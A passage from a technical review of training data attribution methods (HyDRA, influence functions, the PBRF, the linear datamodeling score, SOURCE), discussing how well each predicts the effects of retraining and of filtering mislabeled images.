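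The computation needed for retraining would not have been an obstacle. Exact forward accumulation uses one Hessian-vector product per update for each tracked image, and each product takes about two additional backward passes. Retraining the network without that image takes one backward pass per update. It would therefore have taken roughly half the computation to leave out each of the 500 images in turn, with the same starting values and batches, and measure the change in test loss. Some changes might have been too small to separate from rounding errors, but that would have been useful to know too.

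The two correlations only partly determine how well each method would predict the results of retraining. Spearman's correlation is an ordinary correlation between ranks, so if we know how two sets of scores each correlate with a third, the correlation between the two must lie within certain limits. Suppose the exact contributions had a correlation of 0.5 with the results of retraining. The correlation for the fast version would then be between 0.35 and 0.64, and for influence functions between −0.09 and 0.91. The fast version would therefore predict retraining about as well as the exact one on these images. We can't tell from this experiment how good either of them is, or whether influence functions would be worse. Researchers later took up that question, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) included the fast version of HyDRA among the methods it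 compared.

### From 49 hours to three minutes

Leaving out the Hessian makes tracking much faster. Chen and colleagues tracked 20,000 training images for one epoch on DenseNet-40, their network for CIFAR-10, using a server with two graphics cards. The exact version took about 49 hours and the fast one about three minutes, which they report as a 971-fold speed-up. At these rates, tracking the same images through the full 150 epochs would take about ten months with the Hessian and seven and a half hours without it.

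This comparison is with exact forward accumulation, the slowest way to get the exact derivative for so many images. An epoch has 625 updates, so tracking 20,000 images forward takes 12.5 million Hessian-vector products. Reverse accumulation takes 625 for each test loss, or nine seconds at the 49-hour run's speed of about 14 milliseconds per product. It would also need a gradient for each training image every time the image appears, but so does the fast version. For the full run, reverse accumulation would have to store the parameters at all 93,750 updates, which would take 66 gigabytes, compared with the 56 that HyDRA needs to track all 40,000 training images at once.

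If we only want contributions to the average test loss, we can keep the Hessian with little extra computation. HyDRA's fast version becomes worthwhile when we want to explain many separate predictions. For 10,000 test images, reverse accumulation would need 10,000 of those nine-second passes, or about 25 hours, for every epoch of training. HyDRA would still need only one run and a dot product for each pair of training and test images. However, the fast version's accuracy is least certain for single predictions, because the published comparison used contributions to the test set as a whole.

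## 2021: using the contributions to inspect networks and clean labels

Chen and colleagues used HyDRA's contributions to inspect the training images with extreme values, compare class averages, delete low-contribution images from training sets full of wrong labels, and try to separate right labels from wrong ones by clustering. Inspecting images and classes only shows whether the contributions seem sensible. The experiments with wrong labels are stronger tests because the right answer is known, but finding wrong labels is not the same as explaining a prediction.

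### Images with extreme scores

They first computed every training image's contribution to the average loss on the 10,000 test images, and picked out a few images with extreme values:

| Dataset | Mean of all contributions | Standard deviation | Image | Its contribution | Standard deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −3.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | A 5 that looks like a 6 | −1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 84 |
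| MNIST | −3.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | An 8 with an unusual upper half | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | A coat that the network takes for a pullover | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | An untypical deer | −1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 |

Chen and colleagues say the means are close to zero because one example in a large dataset matters little. But in the fast version, the mean could be close to zero even if single images mattered a lot. The sensitivities of all the training images add up to N times the total change in the parameters during training, apart from a small term for weight decay. The mean contribution therefore depends only on that change and the final test gradient, so it can't be used to judge how much individual images matter.

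The standard deviation is a better measure, and by it the two digits are highly unusual but the deer is not. If the CIFAR-10 contributions followed a bell curve, about 40 of the 40,000 training images would score lower than the deer.

The ambiguous 5 is the image that contributed −0.31 to the test image of a 6 that the network misclassified as a 5. Its contributions average −1.0 × 10⁻⁴ over 10,000 test images, for a total of −1.0, so this one 6 accounts for nearly a third of its net harm. The unusual 8 contributed 0.091 to a test image of an 8, but the network still classified that test image as a 3 with a confidence of 0.80.

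Both training digits look odd, but one does harm and the other helps. Signed scores have the advantage of showing this difference. Many methods for finding wrong labels use self-influence, an example's effect on its own loss, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that strong self-influence is typical of outliers as well as wrong labels. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) points out that rare examples can easily look mislabeled, although they may carry the most information about a small group. An odd example's contribution to the loss on held-out images can at least show whether it helped the network with those images.

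A few odd images are still weak evidence. We would need to know how many of the images with extreme scores look odd, and whether ranking images by training loss would have found the same odd ones.

### Which classes help each other

For their second use, Chen and colleagues made a ten-by-ten table by averaging C(i, j) over all pairs of training and test images for each combination of training class and test class. For MNIST, each entry is an average over about five million pairs. They then divided each entry by the square root of the product of its row sum and column sum.

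In all three datasets, the largest entry in every row and column was on the diagonal, so training images helped most with test images of their own class. Some pairs of classes had low scores in both directions: 3 and 5, 2 and 7, and 4 and 9 in MNIST; pullover and coat, T-shirt and shirt, and sneaker and ankle boot in Fashion-MNIST; and automobile and truck in CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues explain that these classes look alike, so lowering the loss on one tends to raise it on the other.

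The last layer of the network is enough to produce this pattern. Take the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the ten output scores. It consists of the ten predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the one for the labeled class. Suppose the network gives a training image of a 3 a probability of 0.7 of being a 3 and 0.3 of being a 5. The gradient is then −0.3 for the class 3 and +0.3 for the class 5. For three test images, the dot products are:

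| Test image | Predicted probabilities | Dot product with the training gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A 3 | 0.8 for 3, 0.2 for 5 | 0.12 |
| A 5 | 0.8 for 5, 0.2 for 3 | −0.12 |
| A 7 | 0.8 for 7, 0.2 for 1 | 0 |

The fast version adds up dot products of this kind. To get the last layer's part of the score, we multiply each by the dot product of the two images' inputs to that layer, which can't be negative if the inputs come from ReLUs. The last layer's part is therefore never negative for two images with the same label, and it is most negative for images from classes that the network confuses. For the same reason, every training 7 seemed to help with a test 7 when Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian.

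Even an untrained network would give a strong diagonal. If it assigns every class a probability of 0.1, the dot product is 0.9 for two images with the same label and −0.1 for two with different labels. The diagonal is a useful check that the program works, but not evidence that the scores are accurate. The competing pairs do reflect the trained network's behavior, though counting its mistakes by class would probably reveal the same pairs.

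The sizes of the entries are harder to interpret. The square root exists only if the row sum and the column sum have the same sign, and they may not when many contributions are negative. The division also inflates any row whose positive and negative entries nearly cancel.

### Deleting images with low scores

The third use was cleaning a dataset. Chen and colleagues gave 50% or 80% of the images wrong labels at random, trained a network, and estimated every training image's contribution. They deleted the 50% or 80% of images with the lowest contributions, and retrained from scratch on the rest for 20 epochs. The final accuracies were:

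| Dataset | Wrong labels | No filtering | Influence functions | HyDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80% | 72.93% | 90.07% | 98.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80% | 78.52% | 63.20% | 86.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 31.36% | 42.12% | 72.01% |
| MNIST | 50% | 94.65% | 93.83% | 98.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50% | 87.44% | 76.70% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 68.91% | 58.34% | 75.06% |

HyDRA did better than influence functions in all six cases and better than no filtering in five. The gains at 80% are large, and random deletion is unlikely to have produced them, because it would have left far fewer images with the same share of wrong labels.

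On Fashion-MNIST with 50% wrong labels, there was little accuracy to gain from filtering. The network reached 89.99% when all its training labels were correct, only 2.55 points more than when half were wrong. Random errors do little damage because no single wrong label becomes common. If they are spread evenly over the nine other classes, a coat is still nine times as likely to be labeled "coat" as any other particular class. Filtering removes many of the errors but also halves the training set, and here the two effects roughly cancelled. With 80% wrong labels, the correct label is only 2.25 times as common as each wrong one.

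The MNIST results at the two noise rates are identical to the last digit. One would expect a better result at 50% noise, because the filtered training set contained 25,000 images instead of 10,000 and the errors should have been easier to find. The match may be a coincidence, but it could also be a copying error.

Chen and colleagues do not say whether they estimated the contributions on the validation set or the test set. If they used the test set, the reported accuracies are too high for both methods, because they would have used the test labels to help choose the training images.

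Each set had 10,000 images, presumably with correct labels. At 80% noise, the MNIST training set had only about 10,000 correct labels itself, and the CIFAR-10 training set about 8,000. Someone with 10,000 correctly labeled images could have trained on those directly. Without a comparison to that approach, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from recovering correctly labeled images from the noisy set and how much was available from the clean images alone.

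The experiment also assumes that we know the noise rate, because HyDRA deleted exactly as many images as had wrong labels. If someone expected 80% wrong labels in a set of 50,000 images and the true rate was 50%, the filter would delete at least 15,000 correctly labeled images. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly points out that TracIn's results show how well it ranks examples, but not whether a good threshold exists. According to George and colleagues, the right threshold depends on the method and on the amount and structure of the noise, and choosing it by cross-validation probably requires correctly labeled validation data.

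### Clustering by sign

The fourth use doesn't need a threshold. Chen and colleagues gave half of the training images wrong labels and trained for 50 epochs. For each training image, they estimated its contributions to 1,000 validation images and kept only the signs, as a list of 1,000 values that were each +1 or -1. They then clustered the training images within each labeled class by these lists, hoping to separate the correctly labeled images from the mislabeled ones.

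This might work because a real 3 labeled 3 tends to help with validation 3s, while a 7 labeled 3 teaches the network to read 7s as 3s and so tends to harm the validation 7s. The two images' lists of signs then differ in the entries for validation 7s.

They used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between each cluster and the true group. The averages over the ten classes were:

| Dataset | Group | HyDRA | Influence functions |
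|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Correct labels | 97.13% | 71.89% |
| MNIST | Random labels | 97.16% | 67.19% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Correct labels | 78.06% | 41.26% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random labels | 77.73% | 33.22% |

If each cluster has the right size, an overlap of 78% means about 88% of its images belong there, and an overlap of 97% means about 98.5% do. Splitting a class in half at random would give an overlap of about 33%, so influence functions did little better than chance on Fashion-MNIST.

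HyDRA's results are good, but it was tested with half the labels wrong, which suits a method that looks for two groups. With 5% wrong labels, the clustering could easily find some other division, such as two ways of writing a 7. The contributions also depend on the labels of the 1,000 validation images, although Chen and colleagues call the method unsupervised. Someone still has to look at a few images from each cluster to see which contains the errors.

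### Training loss as a simpler method

The main omission in these experiments is a comparison with simpler ways of finding wrong labels. TracIn was already available, as was the training loss, which takes almost no extra computation. A network usually learns the common pattern first, so an image with a wrong label tends to have a high loss until the network memorizes it. Koh and Liang had found that influence functions did better than training loss in their test on spam, but their classifier was linear.

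The year before HyDRA appeared, Mercier, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data*, got the opposite result with neural networks. They flipped labels in three sets of time series (synthetic data with anomalies, pen movements for written characters, and FordB), and ranked the training examples by loss, influence functions or representer points. With a tenth of the labels wrong, checking the first tenth of each ranking found the following shares of the errors:

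| Dataset | Training loss | Best of six influence rankings | Better of two representer rankings | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 94.1% | 84.4% | 11.7% | 9.4% |
| Characters | 87.7% | 81.2% | 38.4% | 8.7% |
| FordB | 70.9% | 45.7% | 9.4% | 11.4% |

The comparison even favours influence functions, because the best of the six rankings differed between datasets and a user would not know which to choose. Ranking by loss failed when the network had not learned the task. With half the anomaly labels wrong, the network's accuracy was 17%, and checking the 10% of examples with the highest loss found only 3.4% of the errors.

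Loss can also fail when a network has learned its training set too well. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned image networks for 40 epochs, until they had fitted nearly all the wrong labels. They measured each score by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing. For one of their networks on CIFAR-10, the results were:

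| Wrong labels | Loss after 2 epochs | Loss after 40 epochs | Self-influence after 40 epochs | TracIn, five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17%, by human annotators | 0.993 | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.985 |
| 40%, by human annotators | 0.980 | 0.757 | 0.747 | 0.934 |
| 20%, random | 0.999 | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.985 |
| 60%, random | 0.992 | 0.757 | 0.734 | 0.842 |

When the measurement was taken mattered much more here than whether it used loss or gradients. At the end of training, loss and self-influence were about equally poor. After two epochs, loss alone did better than TracIn with five checkpoints. *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* (2023) suggests a similar explanation for TracIn's weaker result on Fashion-MNIST, where the checkpoints started at epoch 20 and the network could already have memorized some of the errors.

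The same effect may partly explain why HyDRA outperformed influence functions, since HyDRA's scores include gradients from early in training. If so, using the loss from an early epoch might have cleaned the three datasets just as well, without the 25 gigabytes that HyDRA needs to track every MNIST image.

Later studies don't settle the matter. The benchmark by George and colleagues covers ten detection methods, including TracIn, self-influence and loss, but not HyDRA, which seems to be missing from other comparisons too. The ranking of the methods also varies. *f-INE* (2025) reports that its own method and TracIn performed nearly the same on MNIST with 20% wrong labels, and that influence functions did slightly worse. *Integrated Influence* (2025) reports similar AUCs for all the methods it compares, using 1,000 training examples with 10% of the labels flipped.

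Most of these tests, including those by Chen and colleagues, use random errors, which are easier to find than real ones. Li, Fan and colleagues found that the loss after 40 epochs had an AUC of 0.929 when 20% of the labels were random errors, but 0.842 when 17% were human errors. People tend to confuse classes that look alike, such as pullovers and coats. When Li, Fan and colleagues moved 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100 to a related class, TracIn's AUC was only 0.709. HyDRA's filter might also do worse on such errors. The networks in HyDRA's tests were also small.

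### When retraining is necessary

A list of labels to check does not require accurate contributions. The errors only have to rank near the top, and a false alarm takes just a glance at an image to dismiss. It therefore makes sense to try the early training loss first. But a training image's loss is the same whichever prediction we want to explain, so it does not show how the image influenced that prediction. Mercier and colleagues name this as the loss's only drawback. HyDRA can connect the misread 6 to the ambiguous 5, which gives a person debugging the network a specific image to look at and a hypothesis to test.

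Deleting examples without looking at them is riskier and needs to be tested by retraining. Mercier and colleagues concluded that deleting the examples their methods flagged worked no better than keeping them. Li, Fan and colleagues had more success with a score based on which parameters an example's gradient would change most. Deleting the flagged examples raised test accuracy in all 22 of their noisy settings, by 11.6 points on average. Deleting the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the gain. In the 11 settings where they also tried deleting examples by final training loss, accuracy averaged 85.8% with that method and 90.2% with their own score.

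Chen and colleagues also retrained their networks, but the retraining does not confirm the individual contributions. Each contribution estimates the effect of removing one image, whereas the filter removed 25,000 or 40,000 MNIST images at once. The filter also uses only the order of the contributions, not their size.

A method that perfectly estimates the effect of removing an example may still not be the best at finding wrong labels. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* compared several methods, and scores based on actual retraining were the worst at finding wrong labels, probably because of random variation between runs. KNN-Shapley, a method based on an example's nearest neighbours, was the best. Success at finding wrong labels is therefore poor evidence that a method can predict the effect of removing an example.

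Retraining the network for 20 epochs without the ambiguous 5, with the same starting values and batches, would directly test the estimate of its effect on the misread 6. If the estimate is right, the loss on the 6 should be about 0.31 lower than in the original run.

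## 2020–2024: what the scores were supposed to predict

Retraining a network without one example seems like the obvious way to test an estimate of that example's contribution. Influence functions had passed this test on a very small network, but their estimates often failed it on larger ones. Researchers then disagreed about whether the estimates or the test was at fault.

### The fragility results

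Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with networks small enough that they could invert the whole Hessian. This let them separate the formula's errors from those of Koh and Liang's sampling method. They trained the networks on Iris, a small set of flower measurements, and chose the test flower with the highest loss. For the most influential sixth of the training examples, they compared each example's estimated influence with the effect of removing it and training for another 7,500 steps from the final parameters.

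For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so damping was needed. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered the correlation, considerably by eight layers, and raised the largest curvature of the loss. The sampling method made the estimates only slightly worse, so most of the error came from the formula itself.

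They then returned to Koh and Liang's convolutional network for MNIST. With weight decay, the estimates for the 100 most influential training images were mostly good, although the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. For 100 images with much smaller estimated effects, the correlation fell significantly. Koh and Liang had tested only images with large estimated effects.

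For larger networks, Basu and colleagues took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the most influence on it. The Spearman correlations were:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang's network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
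| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the correlation falls as the networks get deeper. The benefit of weight decay is less consistent, since three of the five networks did better without it on CIFAR-10. Small differences in the table mean little, because each number comes from one test image and 40 training images. With 40 unrelated pairs, chance alone gives correlations with a standard deviation of 0.16.

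On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues used two test images and the 50 most influential training images for each. They removed one training image at a time and trained for two more epochs, and all the correlations were below 0.15. But when they trained for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Removing one image in 1.2 million could hardly have an effect that large, so the experiment mostly measured the extra training, and we can't conclude much about influence functions from it. Basu and colleagues doubted that retraining without a single image gives reliable results at this scale, and suggested removing groups instead.

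### One example against the noise

Retraining from scratch avoids the effect of extra training, but not the random variation between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports pairs of runs, identical except for the random seed, whose test accuracies differed by more than 1%. It argues that the networks were almost equally good and that the difference came from the limited size of the test set. After 64 epochs of training, the network that did best on one half of the test images was no better than average on the other half. But equally good networks can still make different mistakes, which matters when explaining a single prediction.

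Suppose the loss on a test image varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing a training image raises the average loss by 0.001. To measure that rise with a standard error of 0.0005, we would need 80,000 runs with the image and 80,000 without it.

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) tested how serious this is on the full MNIST training set, using 1,000 pairs of training and test images and five checkpoints from each of ten runs. A high p-value means that random variation could easily account for the measured effect of removing the training image. The average p-value was 0.761, higher than the 0.5 or so we would expect if no image had any effect. A minority of pairs had stable effects, but for the rest, a method could have estimated the true effect perfectly and still shown no correlation with the measured one.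 *f-INE* warns that deleting data because of its scores in one run may lower performance in the next.

### Five reasons for the mismatch

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, asked how much of the mismatch was error at all. They went from retraining to the influence function by changing one thing at a time, and measured how far each change moved the network's outputs. This divided the mismatch into five parts:

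1. **Warm-start gap.** Retraining starts from the original starting values, but an influence function describes what happens near the final parameters. If the loss has many minima, the two can lead to different ones.
2. **Proximity gap.** Damping acts as a penalty for moving away from the final parameters, so the estimate describes a network that can't move freely.
3. **Non-convergence gap.** If training stopped early, continuing it without one example also means more training on all the others.
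4. **Linearization error.** The influence function is a straight-line estimate of a curved response.
5. **Solver error.** Conjugate gradients and sampling find the product with the inverse Hessian only approximately.

The third can be far larger than the effect we want to measure. The one-number "network" trained on ten thousand copies each of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 stopped at w = 3.5. Removing a single 10 should lower w slightly. But if we then continue training to the minimum, w rises by 0.49988, because the minimum is at the mean of the remaining numbers.

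Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, for each of a range of models. For logistic regression with weight decay, all five parts were small. For neural networks, the first three accounted for most of the mismatch, and linearization and solver errors were usually at least ten times smaller. In a small transformer language model trained for ten epochs, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

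The results partly conflict with those of Basu and colleagues, who had found that retraining from scratch and retraining from the final parameters gave similar answers. Bae and colleagues also found no strong relationship between a network's depth and the size of the five parts, and found that the linearization error fell as networks got wider.

### The question that influence functions answer

Bae and colleagues call the first three parts gaps because they reflect a different question, not a wrong answer. They define this question with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the finished network would change if we reduced the weight of one training example while trying to keep its other predictions and its parameters as they are. With w_T for the final parameters, it is

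w(ε_i) = the w that minimizes (1/N) Σ_k D_k(w, w_T) + ε_i ℓ_i(w) + (δ/2)‖w − w_T‖²

where ε_i = −1/N removes example i, as before, and δ is the damping constant. The last term penalizes movement of the parameters. D_k is the Bregman divergence, which penalizes changes in the network's output for training example k. If y is the new output and y′ the old one,

D_k = ℓ_k(y) − ℓ_k(y′) − ∇ℓ_k(y′) · (y − y′)

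The Bregman divergence is the loss at the new output minus its linear approximation around the old output. It is zero when the output stays the same, and never negative if the loss is convex in the output, as cross-entropy is. Using it in place of the training loss has the same effect as replacing the training labels with the network's own predictions. The final parameters are then already a minimum, even if training stopped early, and only the change in the weight of example i can move them.

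For the one-number network, D_k is ½(w − 3.5)². Without damping, removing a single 10 lowers w by 0.00013. Repeating the original three-step run without that 10 lowers w by almost the same amount.

Bae and colleagues compared influence functions with three measured quantities on a tenth of MNIST. The Spearman correlations for the change in test loss were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the final parameters | PBRF |
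|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Influence functions failed to predict retraining from scratch but approximated the PBRF well, except for the ranking on LeNet. Bae and colleagues concluded that the estimates need not be fragile, and that the PBRF can replace retraining for finding influential or mislabeled examples. This is a reasonable reply, because finding wrong labels does not require predicting retraining accurately.

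But the match with the PBRF is weaker evidence than the correlations suggest. An influence function is by construction a straight-line approximation to the PBRF, so a close match shows that the approximation and the solver worked, not that the PBRF is worth knowing. The PBRF also holds the network's other predictions nearly fixed, so it leaves out what the network would have learned instead. It can show that the finished network relies on the ambiguous 5 when it misreads the 6, but not whether a network trained without that 5 would have read the 6 correctly. Hypergradient methods are meant to estimate that, so the PBRF can't replace retraining as a test for them.

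### Removing groups: the linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) became the standard test, and it involves retraining the network on random subsets of the data. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) traces the score to a 2023 paper by Park and colleagues. The LDS builds on the datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues (2022), which predict a network's output from the list of examples in its training set.

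To compute the LDS for one test example, we remove a random group of training examples, often half of the training set, retrain several times with different seeds, and average the measured changes in output. The predicted change is the sum of the removed examples' contributions. We repeat this for many groups and compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured changes. The final score is the average of these correlations over test examples.

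Suppose there are four training examples, A, B, C and D, with estimated contributions of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. Removing each possible pair might give:

| Pair removed | Predicted rise in loss | Measured rise | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.8 | 0.70 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C | 0.6 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C | 0.4 | 0.10 | 3 | 4 |
| A, D | 0.3 | 0.35 | 4 | 3 |
| B, D | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
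| C, D | −0.1 | −0.02 | 6 | 6 |

The LDS is 0.89. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) describes the score as measuring how well a method predicts the exact magnitude of a change, but the LDS is a rank correlation, so it measures only how well the method predicts the order of the changes.

Groups are easier to test because their effects are larger while the noise between runs stays about the same. If the effects of single examples add up, then with 50,000 examples the effects of removing random halves vary about 112 times as much as those of removing single examples, so measuring them equally well would take about 1/12,500 as many runs. Group tests still provide some evidence about single examples because, when effects add up, the ordinary correlation between predicted and measured effects is the same for random groups as for the examples in them.

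The effects of individual examples don't always add up to their combined effect, for example when the data contain near copies. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore describes the LDS as measuring how useful the scores are when added together. The LDS is also a severe test for a hypergradient, because it uses a slope at the full dataset to predict what happens when half the data is removed.

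Even with groups, noise can hide much of a method's accuracy. Vary and colleagues divided the variance between retrainings on the same subset by the variance between subsets, and got 0.19 and 0.39 for two language models but 3.43 for an image network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10. At a ratio of 3.43, a perfect method would show an ordinary correlation of only 0.48 with one retraining per subset, 0.77 with five and 0.92 with twenty. Scores from papers that used different numbers of retrainings are therefore hard to compare. Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating the noise variance from as few as two retrainings per subset and subtracting it.

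### SOURCE: a training run in a few segments

Two years after defending influence functions with the PBRF, Bae and Grosse returned to predicting the effects of retraining. With two colleagues, they introduced SOURCE in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. SOURCE approximates the derivative through the training run using a handful of checkpoints, while SGD-influence needs the parameters at every update.

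SOURCE divides training into segments, typically early, middle and late. Within a segment of K updates, it replaces the learning rate, the Hessian and the gradient of training example i with their averages, η, H and g. It also averages over the random choice of batches. An update uses example i with probability about B/N, and when it does, leaving the example out adds (η/B)g to the shift in the parameters. On average, each update therefore multiplies the existing shift by I − ηH and adds (η/N)g.

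If the shift is zero at the start of the segment, it grows to a geometric series with a closed form:

r = (η/N) [I + (I − ηH) + … + (I − ηH)^(K−1)] g

r = (1/N) (I − (I − ηH)^K) H⁻¹ g

The segment also multiplies any shift left over from earlier segments by S = (I − ηH)^K. For small steps, this power is close to the matrix exponential e^(−ηKH), which multiplies a shift by e^(−ηKh) in a direction with curvature h. SOURCE uses the exponential in both formulas. With three segments, the estimated shift at the end of training is

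d = r_3 + S_3 r_2 + S_3 S_2 r_1

and its dot product with the test gradient is the estimated contribution.

In a direction with curvature h, a single segment multiplies g/N by (1 − e^(−ηKh))/h. With 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.1, this factor and those of the other methods are:

| Curvature | SOURCE | Influence function | Influence function, damping 0.1 | Fast version of HyDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
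| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 100 | 9.1 | 10 |

Training has had time to settle in the steep direction, so SOURCE agrees with the influence function there. In the flat direction it has barely begun to settle, and the updates add up, as the fast version of HyDRA assumes. An undamped influence function is about ten times too large in the flat direction because it describes a minimum that training never reached. Damping of 1/(ηK), which is 0.1 here, corrects most of this error. Koh and Liang had to choose their damping constant by hand, but this derivation ties its value to the length of training, with stronger damping for shorter training.

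If the whole run is one long segment, SOURCE becomes an influence function, except that it uses an average Hessian and gradient instead of the final ones. If each segment is a single update, the closed form gives r = (η/N)g and S = I − ηH, which is the exact recurrence averaged over batches. Using more segments brings SOURCE closer to the unrolled hypergradient but requires more computation.

SOURCE applies these formulas to large matrices by approximating the curvature with EK-FAC, which *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) had used for influence functions. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices. It approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian that has no negative curvature for losses such as cross-entropy. This keeps the calculation stable, but it prevents SOURCE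 from representing shifts that grow due to negative curvature in the true loss.

### How well SOURCE predicted retraining

Bae, Lin and colleagues tested SOURCE with six checkpoints and three segments. On a tenth of Fashion-MNIST, they trained a small network for 20 epochs and computed the LDS from 100 random halves of the data, with ten retrainings for each. They also averaged each method's scores over ten trained networks:

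| Method | LDS, one network | LDS, ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HyDRA, fast version | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

TRAK, Park and colleagues' 2023 method, compresses gradients with a random matrix and estimates curvature from the compressed gradients. It scored low with a single network because it relies on averaging over networks. Direct estimates of each example's effect, made by comparing 512 networks trained on random halves of the data, scored only 0.11, so even hundreds of retrainings were too few to measure single examples well.

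HyDRA scores poorly, and Bae, Lin and colleagues conclude that it is important to approximate the Hessian accurately. But their formula for HyDRA also omits weight decay, which the original fast version includes. With their settings, weight decay would have reduced the influence of the earliest gradients by roughly 40%, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The result is still hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.986 between HyDRA's two versions in the original paper. If that correlation had held here, the exact version could have scored at most about 0.32. Either dropping the Hessian reduces accuracy more when we explain single predictions, or the derivative of one run poorly predicts the average of many.

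SOURCE with one network also beat the other methods on regression, text classification and language modeling, including a GPT-2 model with about 120 million parameters. With ten networks it had the highest score on every task except CIFAR-10. But every method's score dropped sharply when only one example was removed instead of half the data. For linear and logistic regression, where the exact minimum could be computed each time, influence functions predicted the effects of even single removals well. This supports the view that much of the drop for neural networks comes from noise in the retraining.

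SOURCE should have its greatest advantage when training stops early. To test this, Bae, Lin and colleagues altered 30% of the labels in Fashion-MNIST and 30% of the target values in a concrete-strength dataset, then trained models for only three epochs. Influence functions now did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. On linear models, SOURCE's lead over influence functions shrank with more training, as the formula predicts.

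They also trained networks in two stages and asked how examples from the first stage affected predictions after the second. One network learned from digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then from digits rotated by 30. Another learned from cartoons, photographs and sketches, then from paintings. Influence functions and TRAK cannot separate the stages, so the researchers had to combine the data for those methods. SOURCE gives each stage its own segment and computes S_2 r_1, the part of the first stage's effect that remains after the second. In the early-stopping and two-stage tests, SOURCE with one network usually beat the other methods with ten.

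A further experiment comes closer to explaining a single prediction, because it tests the top of each method's ranking, which is the part a person would read. For each of 100 correctly classified test examples, Bae, Lin and colleagues removed the training examples that a method ranked as most helpful, retrained the network, and checked whether it now got the test example wrong. Removing the examples SOURCE chose changed more predictions than removing those chosen by the other methods, including on CIFAR-10.

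SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same curvature approximation, or three times as much in a slightly less accurate version that averages the parameters within each segment. It also needs checkpoints and a record of the training settings, which people who have only the finished network may lack. Its main assumption, that gradients and curvature stay roughly constant within a segment, may fail badly when a large language model is trained from scratch.

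SOURCE averages over the order of the batches, so it estimates what the training procedure tends to do and cannot trace one particular run. Tracing a single run requires the exact derivative through every recorded update, which Ilyas and Engstrom computed in MAGIC the following year.

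## 2025–2026: exact hypergradients of whole training runs

Reverse accumulation gives exact hypergradients for all the training examples in one backward pass, but storing the whole training trajectory of a large network takes too much memory. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) largely solved this problem with REPLAY, an algorithm that stores a few states of the run and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches them. They used it on models with up to two billion parameters.

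### Going backwards by rerunning training

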